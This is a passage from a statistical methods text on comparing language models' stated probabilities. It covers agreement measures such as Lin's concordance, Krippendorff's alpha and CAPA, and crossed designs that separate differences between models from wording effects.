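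$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - y_i|$$

A and B differ by 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20 points, so their mean gap is 12. A and C are 35 points apart on average, and so are B and C. Repeat noise inflates this measure as it does the gap between two wordings, and the correction for squared gaps works here too.

The mean gap doesn't show whether one model is always higher or how much the gap varies. *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (Vallejos, 2026) describes a method for comparing two instruments that Bland and Altman popularised in medicine in 1986. The researcher calculates the mean $\bar D$ and standard deviation $s_D$ of the signed differences and reports the range $\bar D \pm 1.96\, s_D$, which should contain about 95% of the differences if they follow a bell curve. The mean is 35 points for both B minus C and A minus C, but the range runs from about 20 to 50 for B minus C and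 from about −12 to 82 for A minus C. Subtracting 35 from B's answers would bring them within 10 points of C's on every claim, while subtracting 35 from A's would leave gaps of up to 30 points. Five claims are far too few to estimate the ranges reliably, but A's differences from C clearly vary more than B's.

Percentage points understate disagreements about rare events. If one model gives a dam failure 0.1% and another gives it 1%, they are less than one point apart, yet an insurer who trusted the second would charge about ten times as much. The difference in log-odds captures this:

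$$\left|\ln\frac{x_i}{1-x_i} - \ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i}\right|$$

On this scale, 0.1% and 1% are 2.3 apart, and 50% and 90% are 2.2 apart. In the example, A and B differ by 0.72 on average, so their odds typically differ by a factor of about 2. A and C differ by 1.87 on average, a factor of about 6.5.

Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds. If a researcher replaces 0% with 0.1%, its distance from an answer of 10% is 4.7 in log-odds, compared with only 2.4 if the replacement is 1%. A few such answers can dominate the average, so the researcher should choose the replacement before seeing the data and report it.

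### Correlation and concordance

Pearson's correlation shows how well a straight line predicts one model's numbers from the other's. It divides the covariance of the two columns by the product of their standard deviations:

$$r = \frac{s_{xy}}{s_x s_y}$$

Every pair in the example has a correlation of exactly 1, because B's answer is always 25 plus half of A's, and C's is always 2.5 plus a quarter of A's. Correlation ignores the line's offset and steepness. It is a reasonable measure for someone who plans to recalibrate the models, but a user who gets 90% from A and 25% from C would not say the models agree.

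Rank correlation compares only the order of the claims, so the two models' probabilities don't have to follow a straight line. Spearman's version replaces each probability with its rank and computes Pearson's correlation on the ranks. Kendall's version counts the pairs of claims that both models put in the same order, subtracts the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Both equal 1 for every pair of models here. If a fourth model gave 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90%, its rank correlation with A would still be 1, while Pearson's correlation would fall to 0.73. Rank correlation suits a fact-checker who wants to know which claims to investigate first. Models tend to write round numbers, so there will be many ties, and tied claims usually get their average rank.

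Lin's concordance coefficient, published in 1989, measures how close the pairs of numbers come to being equal:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar x - \bar y)^2}$$

It is 1 only if the two models give the same number for every claim. For A and B, the variances are 800 and 200, the covariance is 400 and the means are equal, so the coefficient is $800/1000 = 0.80$. For A and C, the variances are 800 and 50, the covariance is 200 and the means are 35 points apart:

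$$\rho_c = \frac{2 \times 200}{800 + 50 + 35^2} = \frac{400}{2075} \approx 0.19$$

The coefficient is Pearson's correlation multiplied by a penalty for differences in average and spread. The correlation between A and C is 1, so their coefficient is below 1 only because of the penalty. Adding 35 points to each of C's answers would raise the coefficient to $400/850 \approx 0.47$, and the remaining shortfall would reflect C's narrower range. These calculations divide by $n$ to compute variances, as Lin did. Vallejos divides by $n-1$, which gives 0.22 for A and C. The choice hardly matters with hundreds of claims, but software packages differ, so a study with a few dozen claims should report which version it used.

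### Divergence between forecasts

Jensen–Shannon divergence treats each stated probability as a small distribution over "true" and "false" and measures how easy the two distributions are to tell apart. Let $m$ be the midpoint of $x$ and $y$. The divergence is

$$JS(x,y) = \tfrac12 KL(x \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 KL(y \,\|\, m), \quad KL(p \,\|\, m) = p\log_2\frac{p}{m} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-m}$$

Suppose a coin toss picks one of two models, and then "true" is drawn with the probability that model gives the claim, and "false" otherwise. The divergence is the information, in bits, that the drawn word gives about which model was picked. It is 0 if the models state the same probability and 1 if one is certain the claim is true and the other is certain it is false. For the first claim, A gives 10% and B gives 30%, so the midpoint is 20%. The terms for A and B are 0.053 and 0.041, and the divergence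 is their average, 0.047.

Over all five claims, the average divergence is 0.022 for A and B, 0.139 for A and C, and 0.112 for B and C. A and C have the same mean gap in points as B and C, but their divergence is higher, mainly because they are so far apart on the fifth claim. The measure stays finite when a model states 0%, and it extends to questions with more than two possible answers. It works poorly for rare events, since 0.1% and 1% are only 0.003 bits apart. The arbitrage penalty from the paraphrase check can also serve as a distance between two models if $p$ comes from one and $q$ from the other.

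A low divergence doesn't imply a high correlation. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen et al., 2026) averages the divergence between forecasting systems over 113 questions and describes the systems with low values as making tightly correlated predictions. But if one model gives three claims 48, 50 and 52%, and another gives 52, 50 and 48%, the divergence is below 0.001 while the correlation is −1. Conversely, A and C have a perfect correlation but the largest divergence in the example.

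### Labels and Krippendorff's alpha

Some comparisons collect labels such as "true" and "false", and even when models state probabilities, a researcher may want to know whether they reach the same verdict. The share of matching labels is easy to compute but partly reflects luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by dividing the observed disagreement $D_o$ by the disagreement $D_e$ that would arise if someone shuffled all the labels at random:

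$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and disagreement beyond chance gives a negative value. Suppose the researcher labels a claim "likely" if the model gives it at least 50%. A and B then label claims 3 to 5 "likely" and the other two "unlikely", while C labels all five "unlikely". A and B get an alpha of 1, even though they are 12 points apart on average. A and C disagree on three claims out of five, so $D_o = 0.6$. Their ten labels include three "likely" and seven "unlikely". If one draws two of the ten without putting the first back, the chance that they differ is

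$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 3 \times 7}{10 \times 9} \approx 0.467$$

Alpha is therefore $1 - 0.6/0.467 \approx -0.29$. If "likely" required more than 50%, A's third label would change and alpha would rise to about −0.13, even though the stated probabilities would be the same. So it makes sense to compare the probabilities directly whenever they are available.

For unordered labels, alpha treats any two different labels as equally far apart. *Rating Roulette* (2025) notes that this makes alpha much like a chance-corrected share of exact matches. Equal distances are wrong for a scale from "impossible" to "certain", because "likely" is closer to "certain" than "impossible" is. Other definitions of distance handle ordered labels and numbers. *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) shows that with squared differences, alpha is closely related to the share of all variation that comes from differences between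 the items. Applied directly to the percentages in the example, this version gives 0.82 for A and B and −0.03 for A and C. The second value is lower than Lin's 0.19 because alpha compares the actual gaps with gaps between numbers drawn from a single pool of both models' answers.

Here are the main measures together:

| Measure | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | 12 points | 35 points | 35 points |
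| Mean difference in log-odds | 0.72 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Pearson's correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lin's concordance coefficient | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.022 bits | 0.139 bits | 0.112 bits |
| Alpha for labels, "likely" from 50% | 1 | −0.29 | −0.29 |

### How the choice of questions sets the result

A researcher can make two models look almost perfectly correlated by adding questions that nobody disputes. Suppose two models answer ten contested claims with unrelated probabilities, each varying around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their correlation on these claims is about zero. The researcher then adds five obvious falsehoods, such as "Paris is in Peru", and five obvious truths, and both models give them 1% and 99%. Each of the ten obvious claims lies 0.49 from the common average, so the correlation becomes

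$$r \approx \frac{10 \times 0.49^2}{10 \times 0.49^2 + 10 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{2.401}{2.501} \approx 0.96$$

The models disagree about the contested claims exactly as much as before. The mean absolute difference falls from about 11 points to about 6 because the easy claims, now half of the total, contribute nothing to it. That fall is only in proportion to the share of easy claims, while the correlation rises from about zero to almost 1.

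A set of claims on which every model writes about 50% has the opposite effect. If a model's typical answers vary between claims with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and its answers to a repeated prompt vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then two single runs of this one model correlate at about

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma = 8$ points and claims spread widely enough that $\tau = 30$, the correlation is 0.93. If all the claims are toss-ups and $\tau = 2$, it is 0.06. In both cases, the two runs differ by about 9 points on average. Someone who saw only the second correlation could conclude that the runs came from two models with nothing in common, when they came from the same model.

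Lin's coefficient and alpha share a weakness. Because both compare disagreement with the variation in the data, they can be low even when models agree on almost every claim. Suppose two models each label 99 of 100 claims "true" and one "false", but choose different claims for the "false" label. They agree on 98% of the claims, yet alpha is about −0.005. This low value is defensible, because the labels give no sign that the models can jointly identify a false claim.

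Fixed thresholds for "good" agreement are therefore of little use. Hughes lists a common scale in which an alpha between 0.6 and 0.8 is "substantial" and one above 0.8 is "near-perfect", but adds that the right threshold may depend on the context. In one of Hughes's examples, four people labelled twelve items, with some labels missing. Alpha was 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 1.00, and leaving out one item raised alpha to 0.86. Agreement estimates from a few dozen claims will be similarly imprecise, so a study of that size should report an interval obtained by repeatedly resampling the claims.

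It helps to choose the questions for a stated purpose before collecting answers. Someone who wants to know whether models agree about contested policy claims should leave out questions with obvious answers or report them separately. Either way, the results should include the mean gap and the spread of each model's answers alongside any correlation, so that readers can tell whether the correlation comes from the questions or the models.

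### Chance correction and CAPA

The agreement expected by chance depends on what one holds fixed. Alpha holds the mix of labels fixed, which matters when one label is much more common than the others. In *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing sensitive text from documents, nearly all the text is safe, so a rater who marks everything "safe" without reading it will agree with other raters most of the time.

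Two models can also agree because both are good at the task. If two models are each right on 90% of true-or-false questions and make their mistakes independently, they give the same answer on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of them. If they were each right on only half the questions, they would give the same answer on 50%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, to correct for the agreement that comes from accuracy alone. The researchers wanted to know whether models that grade or train other models make the same mistakes as the models they oversee.

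CAPA starts from the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that the models give to option $o$. Averaged over a set $D$ of questions, the observed agreement is

$$c_{obs} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

The chance term imagines two independent models that are as good as the real ones. Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the real models give to the correct option. Each imaginary model gives that much to the correct option on every question and divides the rest equally among the wrong ones. If every question has $k$ options, the imaginary models agree with probability

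$$c_{exp} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

The score is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the real models achieve:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Goel and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two questions that have two options each. One model gives the first option 90% on the first question and 80% on the second, and the other gives it 70% and 60%. The first option is correct only on the first question. Both models favour the same option each time, so plain agreement is 100%. $c_{obs}$ is 0.61. Both models give the correct option 55% on average, so $c_{exp}$ is 0.505. CAPA is therefore $0.105/0.495 \approx 0.21$.

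CAPA improves on an earlier measure, error consistency, which also corrects for accuracy but uses only whether each model was right or wrong. On a question with four options, error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, while CAPA counts them as disagreement. Error consistency also doesn't take confidence into account, so a probability of 51% on an option counts the same as 99%. If there are two options and the models give only a choice, without probabilities, the two measures are identical.

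CAPA is useful for finding shared mistakes on multiple-choice questions, but it can mislead as a measure of whether stated probabilities match. Two copies of a model that always assigns 80% probability to the correct answer agree completely, yet their CAPA is zero. Their observed agreement is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and the chance term is also 0.68. Goel and colleagues prove that the score approaches 1 only as models become certain, and they see an advantage in counting confident agreement for more than hesitant agreement. This is reasonable if we imagine the models drawing answers at random, since two models that are each 80% likely to pick an option will often pick differently, but it is less helpful when we are comparing stated probabilities and both models have written 80%.

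The score also depends on which claims are true. If claims 1 and 2 in the example are false and the rest are true, CAPA is about 0.05 for A and B and 0.09 for A and C, so C appears more similar to A than B does. If all five claims are false, the scores are 0.16 and 0.08, and the order reverses even though the stated probabilities are the same. C is less accurate in the first case, so chance explains less of its agreement with A. Calculating the chance term requires the correct answers, so CAPA can't be used for disputed moral claims or for forecasts about events that have not yet happened.

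Whether to subtract the agreement that comes from being right depends on the purpose. Someone who relies on one model to catch another's mistakes needs to know whether they fail on the same questions, and plain agreement between two accurate models is weak evidence either way. Someone who wants to know whether two models will give matching answers about a claim has no reason to subtract anything.

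### Why error correlation is not agreement

Studies of forecasting often compare models' errors instead of their forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from each stated probability and correlates the resulting errors between models. These errors correlate even if the forecasts have nothing in common, because both models' errors contain the same outcome. The correlation is therefore not a direct measure of whether models make the same mistakes.

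Let the forecasts be $x$ and $y$ and the outcome $o$. The errors are $x - o$ and $y - o$, and their covariance is

$$\text{Cov}(x-o,\; y-o) = \text{Cov}(x,y) - \text{Cov}(x,o) - \text{Cov}(y,o) + \text{Var}(o)$$

Suppose the two models' forecasts are unrelated to each other and to what happens. The first three terms on the right are then zero, and the covariance of the errors is just the variance of the outcome. For events that happen half the time, this is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Let each model's forecasts have a variance of 0.04, a standard deviation of 20 points. Each error then has a variance of $0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29$, so the correlation is

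$$r = \frac{0.25}{0.29} \approx 0.86$$

Two people who each chose their forecasts at random, independently of each other, would get this result. The baseline depends on how often the events happen and how much the forecasts vary. If the events happen only 10% of the time and the forecasts still have a variance of 0.04, the variance of the outcome is 0.09 and the correlation falls to $0.09/0.13 \approx 0.69$. If the forecasts have a variance of only 0.01, events that happen half the time give a correlation of $0.25/0.26 \approx 0.96$. If two models always state 50%, their errors are perfectly correlated.

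Skill changes the baseline without removing the problem. If a model is calibrated, so that its 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, the covariance of its forecasts with the outcome equals their own variance. If both models are calibrated, with the same variances as before, and their forecasts correlate at $\rho$, the error correlation is

$$r = \frac{0.25 - 0.08 + 0.04\rho}{0.25 - 0.08 + 0.04} = \frac{0.17 + 0.04\rho}{0.21}$$

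This error correlation is 0.81 when the forecasts are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical, so that whole range takes up less than a fifth of the scale. An error correlation such as the average of 0.77 that Spiro reports for three models means little without the baseline for uncorrelated forecasts on the same questions.

One way to find that baseline is to shuffle one model's forecasts among the events that happened, and separately among those that did not, then recompute the error correlation. Shuffling preserves each model's overall accuracy but removes any tendency for the two models to be wrong about the same events. Repeating this many times shows what error correlation to expect without that tendency. A simpler alternative is to correlate the forecasts separately within each group of events, where the outcome is constant and so cannot contribute to the correlation.

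Someone who wants to pool two forecasts can use a measure with no such artefact. Aitchison and colleagues give an identity, due to Krogh and Vedelsby, for the squared error of an average forecast. With two models it becomes

$$\left(\frac{x+y}{2} - o\right)^2 = \frac{(x-o)^2 + (y-o)^2}{2} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

The first term on the right is the models' average squared error. The second is the amount by which pooling reduces that error, and it depends only on the distance between the forecasts. If claim 5 is true, A's 90% and B's 70% have squared errors of 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. Their pooled forecast of 80% has a squared error of 0.04. The reduction of 0.01 equals $0.2^2/4$.

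This gain is relative to the two models' average score, so pooling can still do worse than the better model. If claims 1 and 2 are false and the rest are true, A has a Brier score of 0.09 and C has one of 0.39. Their forecasts are far apart, so the pooled score is 0.04 lower than their average, but at about 0.20 it is still more than twice A's. A researcher choosing forecasts to pool therefore needs to know each model's accuracy as well as the distance between their forecasts.

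### Matching the measure to the purpose

| Purpose | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how far apart two models' numbers are | Mean absolute difference | Signed mean difference and repeat noise |
| Compare probabilities of rare events | Difference in log-odds | How the study treated 0% and 100% |
| See whether models would prioritise the same claims | Rank correlation | Spread of each model's answers |
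| Decide whether one model's numbers can replace another's | Lin's concordance coefficient | Limits within which most differences fall |
| Compare forecasts over several possible answers | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Base of the logarithm |
| Compare labels | Krippendorff's alpha | Share of each label and of exact matches |
| Find shared mistakes on multiple-choice questions | CAPA | Each model's accuracy |
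| Choose forecasts to pool | Mean squared difference | Each model's Brier score |

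## Separating differences between models from wording effects

A researcher can calculate any of these measures from answers to a single wording. If every model answers the same sentence, the researcher will not mistake a difference in wording for a difference between models. However, the result describes agreement on that sentence only, and the models might agree more or less on a paraphrase.

### Two models and two wordings

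Suppose models A and B both answer two exact paraphrases of a claim, and answer each paraphrase enough times that random variation between repeats is negligible. Here are two possible sets of answers.

| Case | Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | A | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | B | 70% | 90% | 80% |

In case 1, the models give the same answer on each wording, and both answers fall by 20 points on wording 2. A researcher who gave wording 1 to A and wording 2 to B would wrongly record a 20-point gap between the models, so the comparison must use the same wording for both.

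Case 2 shows that comparing models on the same wording is not sufficient. Both models answer 70% on wording 1, but A answers 50% and B answers 90% on wording 2. No number of repeats of wording 1 would reveal this gap. A wording effect that differs between models is called a model-by-wording interaction. If both wordings passed the equivalence check, there is no reason to treat one gap as closer to the true gap than the other. The average gap is 20 points, but neither wording produces a gap of 20, so a report should state both the average and how much the gap varies.

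Case 2 is extreme, but milder interactions seem to be common. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) compared different formats of the same prompt. When one format scored lower than another on one model, it also scored lower on a second model less than 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of creatures that models invent, tried six wordings of the request. The rank correlation between the models' scores under two wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Each model gave only ten responses to each wording, so some of the changes in ranking are probably noise.

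### When each model gets its own paraphrase

Giving each model a different paraphrase covers more wordings, but the measured gap between the models then includes the difference between the paraphrases, and extra calls do not remove that difference. With a thousand calls per model in case 1, a researcher would be almost certain of a 20-point gap that does not exist.

Assigning paraphrases to models at random keeps wording effects from biasing the mean signed difference between models, but not the mean absolute difference. Suppose two identical models answer 100 claims. Each claim has two wordings that draw answers 20 percentage points apart, and a coin toss decides which model gets which wording. The signed differences are +20 for about half the claims and −20 for the rest, so they average about zero. But the mean absolute difference is 20 points, and a researcher relying on it would wrongly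 conclude that the models disagree about every claim.

*One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six small embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with about 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks. Selecting prompts to favour a particular model could put any of the six in first place, including models that came last with the default prompts. Similarly, someone who picked each model's paraphrase after seeing the answers could create or hide disagreement between models.

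### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every model answers every paraphrase of every proposition several times. With three models, 40 propositions, five paraphrases per proposition and four runs per paraphrase, this requires $3 \times 40 \times 5 \times 4 = 2{,}400$ calls. The researcher should send the wordings in mixed order so that a model update during the study does not look like a wording effect.

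In this invented example, each model answers each of five exact paraphrases of the Northgate claim 20 times. The researcher then compares the models within each wording and averages the gaps across wordings.

| Wording | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 44% | 9 |
| 2 | 40% | 45% | 5 |
| 3 | 33% | 48% | 15 |
| 4 | 36% | 42% | 6 |
| 5 | 38% | 40% | 2 |
| Average | 36.4% | 43.8% | 7.4 |

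Averaging each model's answers before subtracting would give the same 7.4-point gap, but it would hide how much the gap depends on the sentence. The five gaps have a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so their average has a standard error of $4.9/\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ and a 95% interval from about 1 to 14 points. Pooling the 100 answers from each model and allowing only for repeat noise, with a standard deviation of 8 points, gives a standard error of $8\sqrt{2/100} \approx 1.1$ and an interval from about 5 to 10. That interval is right for these five sentences but too narrow for a claim about how the models would differ on other paraphrases.

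The gaps between the two models have a variance of 24.3 across paraphrases. Repeat noise contributes $2 \times 64/20 = 6.4$ of this. The remaining 17.9, a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, comes from the model-by-wording interaction.

Comparing the models' answers to each wording, rather than their averages across wordings, also prevents missing answers from creating a false gap. Suppose A and B both give 70% for wording 1, but A gives 50% for wording 2 and B gives no answer. Their averages are 60% and 70%, a gap of 10 points, even though they agree on the only wording both answered. Averaging can also hide gaps in opposite directions. If A gives 70% and 50% while B gives 50% and 70%, their averages match even though they differ by 20 points on each wording.

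Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found such reversals in test scores. They gave small models 2,365 multiple-choice science questions under 16 prompt configurations, combining four instruction wordings with four option orders. With no solved examples in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points. With two solved examples, Qwen led by 16.6. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. They found 16 reversals across four sets of questions, and the pooled comparison gave a single winner in 15 of them.

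Li and Ni report results separately for any factor named in the reported result, such as the number of solved examples, and average over all other factors, such as the wording. They decide this before looking at the data. By the same rule, a study of stated probabilities would average over paraphrases but report answer formats and reasoning settings separately.

Li and Ni compared each model's results on one half of the prompt configurations with its results on the other half, so any winner was false. The pooled comparison produced a false winner 18.7% of the time, and their own method did so 3.6% of the time. Their method produces a winner only if the same model leads in every setting, so some of the improvement may come from producing fewer winners overall.

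### A model of the variance

A statistical model can divide the variation in a crossed study among its sources. Let $Y_{pmwr}$ be the probability that model $m$ states for proposition $p$ in wording $w$ on run $r$. Then

$$Y_{pmwr} = \mu + P_p + M_m + (PM)_{pm} + W_{w(p)} + (MW)_{mw(p)} + \varepsilon_{pmwr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the answers, and each other term is a deviation with an average of zero.

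| Term | Source | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| $P_p$ | Proposition | All the models consider this claim more probable than most claims. |
| $M_m$ | Model | This model states higher probabilities in general. |
| $(PM)_{pm}$ | Model by proposition | This model rates this claim higher than its general tendency would suggest. |
| $W_{w(p)}$ | Wording within proposition | This paraphrase draws higher numbers from all the models. |
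| $(MW)_{mw(p)}$ | Model by wording | This paraphrase raises this model's answer more than other models' answers. |
| $\varepsilon_{pmwr}$ | Repeat noise | This run happened to give a higher number than the same prompt usually does. |

The notation $w(p)$ means that each proposition has its own set of wordings. The second paraphrase of the Northgate claim doesn't correspond to the second paraphrase of a claim about interest rates, so an average for "wording 2" across propositions would be meaningless. If a study varies an instruction that accompanies every claim, the analysis should include separate terms for the instruction and its interactions with model and proposition.

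In case 1, the overall average is 60%, the wording terms are +10 and −10, and all other terms are zero. In case 2, the overall average is 70%. The model terms are −10 for A and +10 for B, the wording terms are zero because both wordings average 70%, and each interaction term is +10 or −10. For example, A's probability on wording 1 is $70 - 10 + 0 + 10 = 70$. With only one claim, it is impossible to tell whether A gives lower probabilities in general or only for this claim, so $M$ and $PM$ cannot be estimated separately.

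Subtracting two models' answers to the same wording removes every term that they share:

$$Y_A - Y_B = (M_A - M_B) + (PM_A - PM_B) + (MW_A - MW_B) + (\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B)$$

The first two differences on the right are real disagreement between the models. The other two are error, which the researcher can reduce with more wordings and runs. If A and B had answered different paraphrases, the difference between two $W$ terms would also remain on the right.

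Standard software for mixed-effects regression estimates the variance of each term, provided that each model answers each wording at least twice. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crossed patients with models, prompt templates and answer formats, but had only one observation for each combination and notes that the highest-order interaction is therefore inseparable from the remaining error. In a study of stated probabilities that ran each wording only once per model, the model-by-wording interaction would be inseparable from random variation between runs.

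### Dividing a fixed number of calls

Suppose a researcher can afford 20 calls to each model for each claim. The variance of real differences between models, $M$ and $PM$ together, is 0.010, which is a standard deviation of 10 points. The model-by-wording interaction has a variance of 0.006 and repeat noise one of 0.004, or standard deviations of about 8 and 6 points. With $n_w$ wordings and $n_r$ runs of each, the reliability of the models' averages is

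$$\frac{0.010}{0.010 + \dfrac{0.006}{n_w} + \dfrac{0.004}{n_w n_r}}$$

Reliability is the share of the variation in the models' averages that comes from real differences between the models. It is also the expected correlation between these averages and those from a second study with new paraphrases.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Reliability | Typical error in the gap between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
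| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 14 points |
| 1 | 20 | 0.62 | 11 points |
| 5 | 4 | 0.88 | 5 points |
| 10 | 2 | 0.93 | 4 points |
| 20 | 1 | 0.95 | 3 points |

Twenty calls on one wording reduce the noise term to 0.0002 but leave the interaction term at 0.006, so the reliability is $0.010/0.0162 \approx 0.62$. More calls on that wording cannot raise it above 0.625. Splitting the twenty calls evenly across five wordings keeps the noise term the same but reduces the interaction term to 0.0012, which raises the reliability to $0.010/0.0114 \approx 0.88$.

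Twenty wordings with one call each do best in theory, but the researcher would have to write and check twenty exact paraphrases of every claim and, with only one call per wording, could not separate the interaction from noise. Five or ten wordings are a reasonable compromise. Adding wordings helps less if the models respond to wording in nearly the same way. With an interaction variance of 0.001 and a noise variance of 0.009, one wording gives 0.87 and five give 0.94.

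The formula omits $W$, the wording effect that all models share, because it cancels when models are compared. An estimate of how probable one model considers a claim still includes this effect, so its error variance also includes the variance of $W$ divided by the number of wordings.

### Three decompositions from 2026

Three studies from 2026 divide the variation in models' answers in roughly this way. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) comes closest to the full crossed design. Three models judged whether 141 responses from other models were safe, using five wordings of the instructions and eight runs of each. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and judges' differing reactions to particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Wording accounted for less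 than 0.5% by itself, but its interaction with the judge accounted for 12.4%.

These last two figures are a real example of case 2. A researcher who looked only at the shared wording effect would conclude that wording hardly matters, even though it affects the judges by different amounts. The percentages describe the average over all the responses, so one cannot put them directly into the budget formula for a single claim. But Messing's projections for how to allocate calls support the same conclusion as the example above. Compared with a single judge and wording, three wordings and three judges with no repeats would use nine times as many calls and reduce the standard error by 49%. Five wordings and eight repeats with the same three judges would use 120 times as many calls as the single judge and wording, and bring only about 5% more reduction.

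On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing found much smaller wording effects. The three terms that involve wording contributed 2.7% of the variance, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which did not tell the models to answer with a letter, because it changed the required form of answer. The software cut off many of the replies to that wording, and counting them as wrong would have raised the three terms' share of the variance to 70%. A single faulty prompt can evidently account for most of the variance, so researchers need to check that wordings are equivalent before decomposing it.

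Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from an international survey of values, such as how justifiable abortion is. They used 30 system prompts that combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent, and ran one prompt ten more times to measure repeat noise. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across prompts to the standard deviation across runs and divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 model-question pairs with enough answers.

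This result is a reason for caution about survey answers from a single prompt, but it does not show that the models are indistinguishable in 42% of cases. The spread across prompts includes shifts that all the models share, and comparing the models prompt by prompt would cancel those shifts. Averaging over the 30 prompts would also reduce the noise. However, Nguyen and Ahmad note that they probably underestimated repeat noise for the models they reached through companies' servers.

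The study's clearest evidence that the effect of wording depends on the model comes from a map that places models and countries according to their answers. A change of tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11 units.

In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), Boustanifar and Mansouri gave seven models from different companies the same prompts and 1,946 transcripts of calls between company managers and financial analysts. The models scored the transcripts on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52, ranging from 0.85 for sentiment to 0.23 for a count of specific terms divided by the length of the text. On average, 34.4% of the variance in scores came from agreed-upon differences between transcripts, 33.4% came from general differences between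 models, and 32.2% was specific to a model and a transcript.

Boustanifar and Mansouri used one wording for each measure and ran it once, so their study, like case 2 with wording 1 alone, can't separate differences between models from wording effects. The 32.2% combines real disagreement about particular transcripts with repeat noise and reactions to the prompt. Even the 33.4% may partly reflect how each model interprets that one prompt. The prompt for political risk, for example, included an instruction to answer 0.00 if the text made no explicit reference to such risk. Two models answered 0.00 for over 99% of the calls, while the other five found some political risk in 12% to 42%.

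In one call, managers discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and scored the political risk at 0.75. Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned the tariffs but scored the risk at 0.00. The two models apparently applied different definitions of political risk, and specifying in the prompt whether tariffs count might have removed much of the gap.

### From ratings to probabilities

All three studies measure ratings, test answers or survey responses rather than the probability of a claim. Their method also works for probabilities, since the variance model needs only numbers from a crossed design, but the percentages they report do not carry over. A sentiment score of 0.6 has no fixed meaning, so models can easily differ in how they use the scale, while a probability of 60% has a meaning that all of them could share. General differences between models may therefore be smaller for probabilities.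 Two of the studies varied the wording of the instructions, whereas a study of agreement rewords the claim itself.

The share of variance explained by the prompt depends on what the researcher measures, even within one set of answers. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) collected 100 answers to each of ten prompts from each of 12 models. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% of the variance in fluency.

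Yamin and colleagues provide some direct evidence about probabilities. In the medical tasks described earlier, they also tried a prompt that told the model how they would score its answer. Repeated answers to the standard prompt had a standard deviation of about 10 points in each of the four model settings. The root mean square difference between answers to the two prompts was 7 to 11 points in three settings and 22 points for Llama 4 Scout. With a standard deviation of 10 points, two single answers typically differ by about 14 points, so noise could explain the first three results but not Llama's. On the diabetes task, Llama's repeated answers varied by only 4 points, while changing the prompt moved them by 25. This is an interaction between model and instruction, but the two prompts are not paraphrases because one contains extra information.

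*Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence in answers to 100 questions, using two equivalent wordings of the request. For each model, the two sets of numbers correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. A correlation doesn't show whether one wording produced consistently higher numbers, and random variation between repeated runs may partly explain why the correlations fell below 1. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models with up to 32 billion parameters were worse than larger ones at keeping their written confidence stable when the request changed. It seems likely that the interaction between model and wording is modest when a study compares two strong models and larger when it includes a weak one.

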